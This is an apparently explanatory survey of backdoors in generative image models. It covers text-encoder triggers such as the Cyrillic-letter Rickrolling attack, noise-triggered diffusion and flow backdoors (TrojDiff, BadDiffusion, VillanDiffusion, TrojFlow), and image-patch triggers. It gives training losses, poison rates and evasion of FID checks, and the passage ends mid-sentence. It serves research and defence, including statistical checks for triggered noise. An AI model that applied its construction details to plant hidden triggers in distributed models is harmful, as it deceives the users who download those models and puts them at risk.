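# Backdoors in generative image models: how they are inserted, triggered, aimed and detected

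## What a backdoor in an image generator is

A backdoor in an image generator is a hidden behaviour that someone has added to the model and that appears only when the input contains a particular signal. Some researchers call it a "Trojan". On any other input, the model produces much the same images as an unaltered model would, so ordinary use doesn't reveal the backdoor. The problem arises because most people don't train their own generators but download a model, or part of one, from a party they cannot check.

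In *Rickrolling the Artist*, Struppek, Hintersdorf and Kersting (2022) put a backdoor in Stable Diffusion v1.4, an openly published text-to-image model, by altering only the component that processes the prompt. Given a prompt for boats on a lake, the altered model draws boats on a lake. If one Latin "o" in that prompt is replaced with the identical-looking Cyrillic letter, it draws the singer Rick Astley. Planting such a backdoor took under two minutes. One swapped letter was usually enough, though some prompts needed more to remove every trace of the original request. The model is now old, and the paper left open whether other generators were equally vulnerable. *Token by Token, Compromised* (2026) has since demonstrated backdoors in image models of a quite different design.

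In this example the Cyrillic letter is the trigger, the pattern that activates the backdoor. A trigger can be in the prompt, in an input image or in the random noise that generation starts from. Rick Astley is the target, which is what the attacker wants the model to produce when it is triggered. A target can be one image, a class of images, an object, a style or a bias. Inputs are called triggered if they contain the trigger and clean if they don't.

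Neither the trigger nor the target has to look sinister. Struppek and colleagues also made the ordinary word "male" a trigger that added extra attributes to the men in the picture. They then used the method protectively, mapping words associated with nudity to an empty phrase so that the model ignored those words. The technique is the same in both cases, which differ in who knows about it and who wanted it.

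### Jailbreaks, adversarial inputs and plain poisoning

A jailbreak works on a model that nobody has tampered with. *Responsible Diffusion* (Wei, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a change to the prompt or input image that evades the safety checker and yields unsafe content. An adversarial input also works on an unmodified model. The attacker finds a small, often imperceptible change to the input that makes the model produce a wrong result. Terminology varies between papers. *Attacks and Defenses for Generative Diffusion Models* (Truong, Dang and Le, 2024) classifies prompts crafted to obtain sensitive content as adversarial attacks, but still separates these from backdoors, which require the attacker to interfere with training.

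In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) called adversarial inputs "bugs in non-malicious models" and argued that fixing these bugs would leave backdoors in place, because people build neural networks to recognise some property of an input and treat such inputs specially. The argument also applies to image generators, because a text encoder would be useless if no single word could change the picture.

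In practice, a backdoor is hard to identify from a model's outputs alone. Struppek and colleagues started from an earlier finding that a single non-Latin character can bias the output of models without a backdoor. A strange picture after a Cyrillic letter is therefore weak evidence on its own, but it is a reason to run the same prompt through a known clean copy of the model.

Poisoning means placing altered examples in the training data, and the poison rate is the share of that data that is altered. Poisoning is one way to plant a backdoor, but it can also simply damage a model. Gu and colleagues discuss an earlier attack on a jointly trained classifier, in which poisoning 10% of the data made the model misclassify one class with a 99% success rate. They note that a validation set would probably expose this attack, because the model performs badly on ordinary examples. A backdoored model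 passes the same validation because its owner's test examples do not contain the trigger.

### How the generators work

Most of the research concerns diffusion models, which learn to make images by learning to remove noise. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, gave the formulation that later work adapts. Training starts by spoiling real pictures. Over $T$ steps (1,000 in their experiments) a forward process mixes Gaussian noise into an image $x_0$ until almost nothing of it remains. A closed formula gives the result at any step $t$ directly:

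$$x_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the noise, and $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as $t$ grows. A network called the denoiser, written $\epsilon_\theta$, receives the spoiled image and the step number and predicts the noise. Training reduces the squared error of that prediction:

$$L=\mathbb{E}_{t,x_0,\epsilon}\big[\lVert \epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\rVert^2\big]$$

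To generate an image, a sampler reverses the noising process. It starts with pure noise. At each step, it runs the denoiser to get a prediction, subtracts a scaled portion of that prediction, and adds a little fresh noise, until it reaches step 0. The finished image is the result of many denoiser predictions.

Doing this on full-size images takes a lot of computation. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) moved the process into a compressed space. It uses an autoencoder, a pair of networks in which an encoder shrinks an image into a smaller array called a latent, $z$, and a decoder restores it. Noising and denoising happen on the latent, and the decoder produces the visible image in a single pass at the end. Stable Diffusion works this way.

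The prompt $y$ enters through a text encoder $\tau_\theta$, which turns it into a list of vectors. These reach the denoiser through cross-attention layers:

$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt d}\right)V$$

The queries $Q$ come from the image features, the keys $K$ and values $V$ from the text vectors. Each location in the forming image compares its query with every key and takes a weighted mixture of the values. The textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) describes the effect as letting each spatial location attend to the relevant parts of the prompt. The training loss keeps its form and gains one argument:

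$$L=\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert \epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,\tau_\theta(y))\rVert^2\big]$$

Stable Diffusion uses the pretrained text encoder from CLIP, a system that learned to match images with their captions. The denoiser receives the prompt only as the encoder's vectors, so Struppek and colleagues could redirect the whole model without changing the denoiser. They trained a copy of the encoder to return, for any triggered prompt, the vectors that the original encoder gives for the target description. They also trained it to reproduce the original vectors for clean prompts.

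Editing models take an image as well as text. *InstructPix2Pix* (Brooks, Holynski and Efros, 2022) describes one built on Stable Diffusion, in which the user supplies an image and an instruction such as "Turn him into a cyborg!". The model concatenates the input image's latent with the noisy latent as extra channels at the denoiser's first layer, while the instruction enters through cross-attention, as usual. Separate scales set how closely the output follows each input. An attacker can therefore place a trigger in either input or split a combined trigger across both.

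Newer image generators include rectified-flow and autoregressive models. *ConceptAttention* (2025) describes Flux and Stable Diffusion 3 as rectified-flow models, which learn straight paths between noise and image, so the intermediate state is $(1-t)x_0+t\epsilon$. They can still be trained to predict noise, so much of the vocabulary above applies to them. In an autoregressive model, a tokenizer converts an image into a sequence of discrete codes, and the model predicts each code from those before it, as a language model predicts words. These models have no starting noise image in which to hide a trigger. Some, which *Token by Token, Compromised* calls unified, generate text and image codes with one shared network. According to the same paper, backdoor research on text-to-image generation has concentrated on diffusion, so the older results provide little direct evidence about autoregressive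 models.

### Who could plant one

| Attacker | What the attacker controls | What the victim sees |
|---|---|---|
| Data supplier | Some of the training images and captions | A collection too large to inspect by eye |
| Model publisher | Training data, training objective and final weights, for a whole model or one component | Weights, a description, sample images, quality scores |
| Adapter author | A small add-on file of weights, such as a LoRA, that changes a larger model | The file and its samples, on top of a base model that may be genuine |
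| Code supplier | The program that loads the model or edits the prompt on its way in | Software that works and pictures that look right |

The publisher has the most freedom. Chou, Chen and Ho (2022), in *How to Backdoor Diffusion Models?*, allow this attacker to change both the data and the loss, and to start from someone else's clean model. The victim downloads the model, computes standard quality scores and accepts it only if they match or beat the scores the publisher advertised. Struppek and colleagues assume a weaker attacker, who has a clean text encoder and a modest set of prompts but knows nothing about the victim's other components. This attacker poisons the encoder and distributes it through a look-alike web address or a malicious code repository. People who download such encoders commonly use them unchanged, so the backdoor does not need to survive further training.

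Evidence about attackers who only supply training data needs careful reading, because a paper can cite that threat but study a stronger attacker. Truong and colleagues list open-source training data as a main reason why diffusion models are vulnerable, alongside public hubs such as Hugging Face where anyone can post a model. *TrojDiff* (Chen, Song and Li, 2023) begins with the difficulty of auditing web data, but its attacker also controls the training procedure. Its success rates therefore do not show what someone could achieve only by adding pictures to a dataset.

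The attacker also needs the trigger to reach the model. Sometimes the attacker types it in. Struppek and colleagues point out that a malicious tool for improving prompts by substituting words could add the trigger without the user noticing. Users could also unknowingly copy a prompt containing the trigger from a website.

Wei and colleagues sort attackers by their access to the finished model. Black-box access gives only the final images, grey-box access adds the intermediate outputs of the denoising steps, and white-box access includes the weights and code. The same categories apply to people checking a model for backdoors. Someone who has downloaded a model can examine its weights, while a customer of a hosted service usually has only the images.

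### What the studies measure

Any claim about a backdoor rests on three quantities: how reliably triggered inputs produce the target, how good the output on clean inputs remains, and how often a clean input produces the target by accident. The last is false activation. Four scores recur:

- Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs that yield the target, as judged by a stated classifier or rater.
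- Mean squared error (MSE) is the average squared difference between the pixels of the output and those of a fixed target image; a low value means the attack worked.
- CLIP similarity is the cosine between CLIP's vector for an image and its vector for a text, here usually the description of the target.
- Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) compares the mean and covariance of image features in a generated set and a real set; lower is better.

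Mean squared error (MSE) makes sense only when the target is one exact picture. For a broader target, such as "a dog" or "a sad style", the attack success rate (ASR) depends on the person or model judging whether the target is present, so studies that use different judges are hard to compare. Struppek and colleagues thought a plain success rate was poorly suited to text-driven generators, and relied on similarity scores and on looking at the images.

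FID is the usual measure of image quality on inputs without a trigger, but it is a poor test for backdoors. When Struppek and colleagues planted more target-prompt backdoors in one encoder, up to 32, the FID improved slightly. Attackers take care to preserve this quality, so a buyer can't rule out a backdoor by checking FID.

False activation, in which a clean input produces the target, is easy to overlook among these measures. Chou and colleagues, for instance, aim for "high utility" and "high specificity", but by specificity they mean that the trigger reliably produces the target. A reader used to medical tests would expect the word to mean that clean inputs don't produce it. FID is little help in detecting false activation, because a handful of stray targets among ten thousand images would barely change the score. The rate matters to anyone checking a model, since an accidental activation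 may be the first visible sign that something is wrong.

### From classifiers to diffusion models

Backdoors are older than modern image generators. Gu and colleagues put them in classifiers, which sort images into categories. They stamped a small pattern on some training images, changed those images' labels and trained as usual. In their street-sign experiments, a yellow Post-it note served as a trigger, and accuracy on clean images fell by less than 1%. The backdoor in a US sign classifier persisted after the model was retrained to recognise Swedish signs, reducing accuracy by 25% on average when the trigger was present.

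*BAAAN* (Salem, Sautter and colleagues, 2020) extended backdoors to models that output images. For an autoencoder, the trigger was a coloured square in the input image, and the target was either a fixed image or the inverse of the input. On CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces, the triggered output differed from the intended inverse by a mean squared error of 0.0036, close to the same model's error of 0.0031 when reproducing clean faces.

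Salem and colleagues also backdoored generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which a generator turns a noise vector into an image while a discriminator learns to tell generated images from real ones. The trigger was one abnormal value in the noise vector. They added a second discriminator, trained on the target images, so that the generator had to fool the original discriminator on clean noise and the second on triggered noise. On clean noise, the backdoored GAN's FID was 0.8% worse than a clean GAN's for handwritten digits and slightly better for two other datasets. These models were small by present standards, but they showed that a generator can learn two image distributions and switch between them when the trigger appears in its noise vector.

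Neither construction fits a diffusion model directly. An attacker can swap a classifier's training labels, but an unconditional diffusion model has no labels, and adding target images to its training set would only make it generate them occasionally, at random. A GAN generator turns noise into an image in one pass, so its training loss can measure the finished image. A diffusion model's loss measures the error in a noise prediction at one randomly chosen step, and every training example lies on a path that ends in standard Gaussian noise. If an attacker adds a pattern to the starting noise, a denoiser trained in the ordinary way has not learned how to get from there to the target.

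To put the trigger in the noise itself, the attacker has to build a second noising process that turns the target into noise shifted by the trigger, and train the denoiser to reverse it at every step. Chou and colleagues' BadDiffusion and Chen and colleagues' TrojDiff both do this, so both require control of the training procedure as well as the data. Struppek and colleagues avoided this difficulty by attacking the text encoder.

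## Backdoors triggered by the starting noise

A diffusion model starts from noise, so the earliest place for a trigger is in that noise. BadDiffusion, by Chou and colleagues, and TrojDiff, by Chen and colleagues, both put the trigger there, and each group claimed to be first. Both mainly attacked unconditional models, which take no prompt and generate small images of objects or faces. These results are from 2022 and 2023 and are weak evidence of how exposed current products are. Later attacks reuse the two papers' constructions, so the constructions matter more than the scores.

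### TrojDiff's second noising process

An ordinary model starts from noise with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 at every pixel. In TrojDiff, the attacker picks a trigger image $\delta$, with pixel values between −1 and 1, and a number $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that sets how much randomness remains. Triggered noise is a weighted average of the two:

$$x_T=(1-\gamma)\,\delta+\gamma\,\epsilon=\mu+\gamma\,\epsilon,\qquad \mu=(1-\gamma)\,\delta$$

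The triggered noise therefore has distribution $\mathcal N(\mu,\gamma^2 I)$ instead of $\mathcal N(0,I)$. Chen and colleagues used two forms of trigger. The blend trigger was a picture of Hello Kitty mixed into the whole noise image at $\gamma=0.6$, so the picture had 40% of the weight. The patch trigger was a small white square in the bottom right corner. For the patch, $\gamma$ is 0.1 inside the square and 1 outside it, so the noise outside the square is unchanged.

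The noising process for target images has to end in this shifted noise. Let $\alpha_t$ be the per-step factor whose running product is $\bar\alpha_t$. A clean step computes $x_t=\sqrt{\alpha_t}\,x_{t-1}+\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\epsilon_t$. TrojDiff shrinks the noise by $\gamma$ and adds a little of the trigger each time:

$$x_t=\sqrt{\alpha_t}\,x_{t-1}+\gamma\,\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\epsilon_t+k_t\,\mu$$

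The numbers $k_t$ have to make the small additions sum to the right total. The closed form that Chen and colleagues aim for is

$$x_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,(\mu+\gamma\,\epsilon)$$

To see that the steps lead there, suppose the closed form holds at step $t-1$ and apply one more step. The coefficient of $x_0$ becomes $\sqrt{\alpha_t\bar\alpha_{t-1}}=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}$. The old and new noise are independent, so their variances add, giving $\alpha_t(1-\bar\alpha_{t-1})\gamma^2+(1-\alpha_t)\gamma^2=(1-\bar\alpha_t)\gamma^2$. The coefficient of $\mu$ becomes $\sqrt{\alpha_t}\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_{t-1}}+k_t$, which has to equal $\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}$. Hence

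$$k_t=\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}-\sqrt{\alpha_t}\,\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_{t-1}}$$

(The paper computes $k_t$ numerically, one step at a time, but the rearrangement gives it directly.) At the last step, $\bar\alpha_T$ is nearly 0, so the image is gone and only $\mu+\gamma\epsilon$ is left.

Suppose a pixel has value −0.5 in the target image, the trigger is white ($\delta=1$) and $\gamma=0.6$, so $\mu=0.4$. At the step where $\bar\alpha_t=0.25$, the image contributes $0.5\times(-0.5)=-0.25$ and the trigger contributes $0.866\times0.4=0.346$, which gives the pixel a mean of 0.096. Its standard deviation is $0.866\times0.6=0.52$. On the clean path, the same pixel would have mean −0.25 and standard deviation 0.87. These distributions overlap too much to identify the path from one pixel, but a denoiser can identify it because it processes thousands of pixels at once.

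### Training on both paths, and the sampler problem

The attacker trains the denoiser on clean and triggered examples together. Let $x_t$ be a training picture noised in the ordinary way, and $\hat x_t$ a target image noised along the triggered path. The joint loss is

$$L=\mathbb E\big[\lVert\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\rVert^2\big]+\mathbb E\big[\lVert\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(\hat x_t,t)\rVert^2\big]$$

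The first term is the ordinary training loss, which preserves the model's normal behaviour. The second trains the model to denoise triggered inputs to the target. No label marks an example as triggered, so the denoiser has to detect the trigger from the noisy image.

In both terms the correct answer is $\epsilon$ alone, without the trigger. This has an awkward consequence for the attacker, because getting from a triggered $x_t$ back to the image requires

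$$x_0=\frac{x_t-\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\big(\mu+\gamma\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\big)}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}$$

and an ordinary sampler has neither $\mu$ nor $\gamma$ in its code. Suppose the noise at the example pixel happened to be 0 and the denoiser predicted that correctly. Then $x_t=0.096$, and the formula above returns −0.5, the right value. The ordinary sampler leaves out $\mu$ and returns $0.096/0.5=0.19$.

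Chen and colleagues therefore give a separate sampling algorithm for triggered noise, which uses both quantities. But their threat model has the victim generate images with the standard algorithm. The separate algorithm is consistent with that threat model only if the attacker runs the triggered sampling or also supplied the victim's sampling code.

### Three targets and how well they worked

Chen and colleagues tried three targets on two datasets, CIFAR-10 (photographs of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes) and CelebA (faces, at 64 by 64). The first target was a class already in the training data. In CIFAR-10 this was horses, and in CelebA it was smiling faces with heavy make-up and a slightly open mouth. The second was a class absent from the training data, the handwritten figure 8. The third was a single fixed picture of Mickey Mouse. The attacker needs no extra pictures for the first target,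 since the horses already in the dataset can be used on both paths.

The table gives the results for DDPM, the standard sampler family. Each pair of figures lists the result for the blend trigger first, then the patch trigger.

| Dataset and target | FID on clean noise | FID of a clean model after equal fine-tuning | Result on triggered noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, horses | 4.74 / 4.70 | 4.60 | ASR 90.1% / 79.3% |
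| CIFAR-10, figure 8 | 4.78 / 4.81 | 4.60 | ASR 99.3% / 99.8% |
| CIFAR-10, Mickey Mouse | 4.59 / 4.63 | 4.60 | MSE 0.000010 / 0.000015 |
| CelebA, chosen face class | 5.44 / 5.86 | 5.88 | ASR 96.9% / 92.4% |
| CelebA, figure 8 | 5.67 / 5.43 | 5.88 | ASR 99.2% / 99.7% |
| CelebA, Mickey Mouse | 5.62 / 5.98 | 5.88 | MSE 0.000010 / 0.000266 |

Chen and colleagues' backdoored CIFAR-10 model has a clearly worse FID than the model they started from, but nearly all of the difference comes from further training rather than the backdoor. The original model had an FID of 3.18, and further training on clean data with the same code raises it to 4.60, so the further-trained clean model is the right baseline. On CelebA, most of the backdoored models scored slightly better than the clean one.

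The success rates depend on the classifier used to measure them. The CIFAR-10 classifier recognised only 90% of real test horses, so 90.1% is about the highest rate to expect. On CelebA, the classifier assigned 89.6% of real target-class faces to the target class, but 96.9% of the generated faces. Chen and colleagues take this to mean that the generated faces are closer to the training data than real test faces are. It could also mean that the generator mostly produces typical faces that are easy to classify. A clean CIFAR-10 model would generate a horse about one time in ten, so even a 79% success rate is a large effect.

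Results were similar with DDIM, a faster sampler that skips most of the steps. Horses appeared in 81.5% to 87.3% of triggered samples and figure 8s in at least 97.6%, on either dataset. Clean quality fell most for the figure 8 on CIFAR-10, where FID rose by an average of 0.57.

Chen and colleagues also followed one setting (DDIM, blend trigger, horses) through training. After 20,000 steps the attack's success rate was 0%. Chance would give 10%, so triggered noise was probably not yet producing normal pictures of any kind. The rate reached 85.9% after 50,000 steps and levelled off at around 100,000 steps. The clean quality scores stayed flat throughout, so someone monitoring only those scores would not have noticed that a backdoor was forming.

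### Why some randomness has to remain

High and low values of $\gamma$ both caused problems. When Chen and colleagues raised it to 0.9 on the horse target, triggered noise looked so much like clean noise that the model sometimes failed to distinguish them, and the success rate fell to 83.4% with DDPM and 79.1% with DDIM. At 0.3, the trigger dominated, and traces of Hello Kitty appeared in the generated images. Between these values, changing $\gamma$ had little effect.

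A pure white square, with $\gamma=0$ inside it, worked badly as the patch trigger for two of the three targets. Chen and colleagues tested this with DDPM on CIFAR-10 by changing $\gamma$ in the patch from 0.1 to 0. Attack precision, the share of generated images that fall within the spread of real target images, dropped from 75.3% to 40.1% for the figure 8 but hardly changed for horses (72.7% to 73.2%). For Mickey Mouse, the error rose from 0.000015 to 0.0024. The visible fault was a grey square in the corner of the output.

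Their explanation is that a pixel with no randomness cannot develop into varied outputs. The sampling formula above makes this more exact. If $\gamma=0$ at a pixel, the denoiser's prediction is multiplied by zero there, and the network has no influence on that pixel at all. Starting from $x_T=\mu$, the formula then returns

$$x_0=\mu\,\frac{1-\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_T}}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_T}}\approx 0$$

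and on a scale from −1 to 1, zero is mid-grey. Later steps don't change it. A small grey square is easy to overlook in a photograph of a horse, but it is plainly wrong in the black margin around a handwritten digit, which matches the pattern of the results. With $\gamma$ at 0.1, the denoiser has some influence again, and that was enough.

### BadDiffusion leaves the sampler alone

Chou and colleagues avoided TrojDiff's sampler problem by teaching the denoiser a different answer. Their noising process for a target image $y$ is

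$$x_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,y+(1-\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t})\,r+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

where $r$ is a training picture with the trigger stamped on it. The random part keeps its full strength, and the path ends in $\mathcal N(r,I)$, ordinary noise laid over the stamped picture. For the earlier pixel, with $r=1$, the mean at $\bar\alpha_t=0.25$ is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.87, the same spread as on the clean path.

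On triggered examples, the denoiser learns to predict the noise plus a multiple of $r$:

$$\epsilon+\frac{(1-\sqrt{\alpha_t})\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}{1-\alpha_t}\,r$$

The reason for this multiple lies in the ordinary sampler, which scales the prediction by $(1-\alpha_t)/\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}$ before subtracting it. This scaling turns the extra term into $(1-\sqrt{\alpha_t})\,r$, exactly the amount of $r$ that the corresponding noising step added. The unmodified sampler therefore removes the trigger along with the noise, and only the starting noise has to differ.

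On CIFAR-10, Chou and colleagues used a grey box and a stop sign as triggers, and five fixed images, including a shoe and a hat, as targets. They conclude that a poison rate of 5% is enough in most settings, but their results only partly support this. They measured structural similarity (SSIM), which is 1 when two images are identical. After fine-tuning with 5% poison, SSIM to the target was between 0.27 and 0.65, which is a poor likeness. It was above 0.9 in every setting at 10% poison, and the match was nearly exact at 20%. When they trained from scratch for eight times as many passes through the data, 5% poison gave an SSIM of at least 0.999 on the two targets they tried. The success of an attack with little poison evidently depends on how long the training lasts.

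Clean image quality improved after fine-tuning with 10% poison. The downloaded model had an FID of 14.83 (lower is better), and the ten backdoored versions scored between 7.4 and 11.0, so a buyer choosing by FID would have preferred any of them to the original. At very high poison rates, the simple grey box trigger raised the FID to as much as 55, while the more colourful stop sign left it below 8. For a model trained on CelebA-HQ, a set of 256 by 256 face pictures, the trigger was a pair of eyeglasses and the target was a cat. A poison rate of 20% produced a recognisable cat and again a slightly better FID than the clean model's.

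Chou and colleagues accidentally found a simple defence, which is to clip the current estimate of the finished image to the valid pixel range at each step. For the hat target at a 10% poison rate, this cut the similarity to the target from 0.97 to 0.28 and left the FID unchanged. They warned that more advanced attacks might get around clipping.

### Other samplers and captions

BadDiffusion's backdoor barely worked with DDIM and DPM-Solver, two samplers that people use to save time. When Chou and colleagues tested a backdoored model on one stop-sign target, the error was about 0.13 with either of them, compared with 0.009 with the standard sampler and 0.148 for a clean model.

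Chou, Chen and Ho (2023), in *VillanDiffusion*, explained the failure and repaired it. The standard sampler adds fresh randomness at every step and corresponds to a stochastic differential equation. Many fast samplers add none and follow an ordinary differential equation that leads to the same distribution of images. The two equations differ in how heavily they weight the score, the quantity that the denoiser estimates:

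$$dx=[f-g^2\,\nabla\log q]\,dt+g\,d\bar w\qquad\text{and}\qquad dx=[f-\tfrac12\,g^2\,\nabla\log q]\,dt$$

The deterministic version gives the denoiser's output half the weight, so a trigger correction of the old size removes only half of what it should. In the general backdoor loss of Chou and colleagues, a switch $\zeta$ sets the size:

$$\Big\lVert\,\epsilon-\frac{2H(t)}{(1+\zeta)\,G^2(t)}\,r-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\Big\rVert^2$$

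$H$ and $G$ follow from the noise schedule and from how fast the attacker introduces the trigger. With $\zeta=1$, the loss suits random samplers and includes BadDiffusion as a special case. With $\zeta=0$, the correction is twice as large and the loss suits deterministic samplers. An attacker therefore has to guess which type of sampler the victim will use. A victim who chooses the other type may weaken the backdoor without knowing it is there.

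Chou and colleagues tested seven fast samplers on CIFAR-10 without changing the samplers' code, and a poison rate of about 10% was enough for the backdoor to work. They classify TrojDiff, by contrast, as an attack that needs access to the sampler. Their method also worked on a latent diffusion model, where the noise is in the compressed space, and on score-based models, which use a different noise schedule. On CelebA-HQ the FID rose by 25% to 85%, which a buyer who compared scores might well notice, though the researchers expected longer training to reduce the gap. The clipping defence did not carry over to most of the deterministic samplers, where it spoiled the clean images and left the backdoor working.

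The same framework covers conditional models, and here the trigger can move out of the noise and into the caption. Chou and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion v1-4 through a LoRA adapter and kept the text encoder frozen. With $c$ for the encoded clean caption, $c'$ for the caption with a trigger word at its end, and $y_t$ for the target image noised in the ordinary way, the loss is

$$\eta_c\,\lVert\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c)\rVert^2+\eta_p\,\lVert\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(y_t,t,c')\rVert^2$$

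The weights $\eta_c$ and $\eta_p$ balance normal behaviour against the attack. The starting noise is not shifted, so no correction term is needed. Struppek and colleagues had placed their backdoor in the text encoder, and this result showed that a model with a clean encoder can still have a backdoor elsewhere.

A frozen encoder limits the choice of trigger. If the encoder gives almost the same vectors for a caption with and without the trigger word, the denoiser cannot separate the two cases. Chou and colleagues tried ten triggers on two captioned datasets, one of faces and one of Pokémon. The invented word "mignneko" changed the vectors substantially and worked well on both datasets. "Anonymous" worked on the face captions but did badly on the Pokémon ones, where it hardly changed the vectors. As the vectors with and without the trigger became more alike, clean captions began to produce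 the target about as often as triggered ones. Because of this false activation, a checker might discover a backdoor with a poorly chosen trigger through ordinary use.

### Flow models need less machinery

Most of the algebra so far exists because a diffusion model's training assumes that every path ends in standard Gaussian noise. Rectified-flow models make no such assumption. They learn the velocity along each straight path, with a loss of the form

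$$\lVert v_\theta(x_t,t)-(x_T-x_0)\rVert^2$$

and the starting points $x_T$ can come from any distribution. Qi and Xu (2024), in *TrojFlow*, backdoored such a model by adding a second set of pairs in which $x_T$ is triggered noise and $x_0$ a target image. They did not need a $k_t$ or a correction term. If the example pixel starts at 0.4 and its target value is −0.5, the velocity to learn is 0.9, and an ordinary sampler that subtracts 0.9 over the whole path arrives at −0.5. The sampler needs no knowledge of the trigger, since the velocity already accounts for it.

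Qi and Xu, using horses as the target on CIFAR-10, reached success rates of 94.1% with the Hello Kitty trigger and 91.6% with the white square. The FID rose from 4.19 to 4.66 and 4.54, respectively. They report a success rate of 75.6% after 20,000 training steps, when TrojDiff had scored 0%, and present this as evidence that flow models are easier to attack. This is plausible given the simpler construction, but the results are only loosely comparable. They copied TrojDiff's figures from its paper, where the early ones came from DDIM and the final 90.1% from DDPM. Their classifier also recognised 99.1% of real horses, compared with 90% for TrojDiff's.

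For fixed-image targets, Qi and Xu paired individual noise images with individual pictures, with up to ten pairs in one model. The errors were between 0.024 and 0.047. They describe the results as nearly identical to the targets, but if the two papers scale pixels the same way, these errors are over a thousand times TrojDiff's error on CIFAR-10. They also report that their adaptation of TERD, a defence that uses optimisation to search for a hidden trigger (trigger inversion), did not recover the trigger. They tested only small unconditional models and left conditional flow models, such as Stable Diffusion 3 and Flux, for later work.

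### A trigger in the picture instead of the noise

*BadRSSD* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) attacks a different use of diffusion, in which a model learns internal representations of images that other systems can build on. The model cuts a picture into patches and describes each with 48 numbers, using principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the data vary most. It adds noise to those numbers, rebuilds the noisy picture from them and learns to recover the clean one.

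The trigger is a patch of random noise in the lower right corner of the input picture. During training, the attacker shifts the triggered picture's compressed description until it equals that of the target. Further loss terms keep the two descriptions close as noise is added and push the decoded output to match the target pixel by pixel. A last term spreads the representations of different images apart, as it does in the clean model, so that the backdoor doesn't leave a suspicious cluster. Since the shift makes the two descriptions identical, it is not obvious from the shift alone how the model recognises the trigger in a new picture, so the other terms must help it do so.

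Wang and colleagues report lower FID and MSE than earlier attacks, and resistance to existing defences. In their setting, the attacker has to control a picture rather than the starting noise. This is easier for a stranger, who can quite easily send someone a picture but can rarely choose the noise that a program draws.

### Who controls the noise?

In normal use, the software draws the starting noise itself, usually from a random seed. A user who runs trusted sampling code on a model backdoored with Hello Kitty noise will never trigger the backdoor, because a random draw will not produce that noise, as the arithmetic below shows. An attacker therefore has to supply the noise, which generally means supplying the code or running the model. Qi and Xu's threat model lets the attacker alter the initial noise in the sampling process given to the user. An attacker with that much control could often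 replace the final picture without training a backdoor, but the backdoor is easier to hide, because a slightly odd line that initialises the noise attracts less attention than a stored image. TrojDiff loses part of this advantage because its sampler needs changes too.

Inpainting, in which a model repairs a damaged picture, is a more realistic route because the trigger arrives with the user's own input. Chou and colleagues gave a backdoored model pictures with added noise, missing lines or a missing box. The model repaired the pictures without the stop sign and returned the target for those with it. The person supplying the noise can also be the model's owner. Chou and colleagues mention that a trigger can serve as a watermark, which the owner would use to query a model and show where it came from.

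Where noise does come from outside, simple statistics will expose a blend trigger. A 32 by 32 colour image has $32\times32\times3=3072$ values. The mean of that many standard Gaussian values has a standard error of $1/\sqrt{3072}=0.018$. An all-white trigger at $\gamma=0.6$ moves the mean to 0.4, so the shift is

$$\frac{0.4}{0.018}\approx 22\ \text{standard errors}$$

Clean noise almost never shifts by more than five standard errors. At the 64 by 64 resolution of the CelebA experiments, the same trigger gives a shift of about 44 standard errors. Even at $\gamma=0.9$, where Chen and colleagues found that the attack weakens, an all-white trigger would give a shift of 5.5 standard errors at the smaller resolution.

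Hello Kitty is not all white, and a trigger with dark and light areas could average out to zero. The mean of the squared values would still reveal such a trigger. Its expected value is 1 in clean noise, but in blend-triggered noise it is $\gamma^2$ plus $(1-\gamma)^2$ times the mean of $\delta^2$. Since no pixel of $\delta$ lies outside ±1, this is at most $0.36+0.16=0.52$ when $\gamma=0.6$. With 3072 values, any trigger image therefore puts the expected value at least about 19 standard errors below 1.

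A small patch gets past both of these whole-image checks. A white square three pixels wide, with $\gamma=0.1$ inside it, changes 27 of the 3072 values and moves the overall mean by less than half a standard error. But it stands out clearly in the corner itself, where nearly all of its values lie between 0.6 and 1.2. The chance that 27 clean values would all fall in that range is below one in $10^{21}$. The check therefore has to scan small regions as well as the whole image. BadDiffusion's triggers keep the noise at full strength and add the pattern on top, so they shift the mean instead of shrinking the spread. A white box the same size as BadDiffusion's 14 by 14 grey one would shift the overall mean by more than ten standard errors.

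None of these checks detects the single-image triggers of Qi and Xu, which are ordinary draws of Gaussian noise. It is safer to discard any noise from outside and draw fresh noise with trusted code. This removes every trigger described here that depends on the starting noise, but it does not stop a trigger in a caption or an uploaded picture.

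## Where a backdoor can enter a text-to-image model

A backdoor can enter a text-to-image model through any of several parts. A typical download contains a dictionary of words and word pieces, a text encoder, a denoiser, an autoencoder and the code that connects them. Many users then load adapters or train the model further on pictures collected by someone else. An attacker needs different access for each route and leaves different evidence.

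The two simplest checks are the checksum and the weight comparison. A checksum is a short fingerprint of a file that changes if even one byte of the file changes. In a weight comparison, the checker subtracts a trusted copy's weights from the suspect model's weights. Both checks need a trusted copy from somewhere other than the suspect model's publisher, since a checksum posted next to a malicious file will match that file.

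### The text encoder

To plant their backdoor, Struppek and colleagues used the original text encoder $E$ as a fixed teacher for its altered copy, the student $\tilde E$. The student learns to minimise

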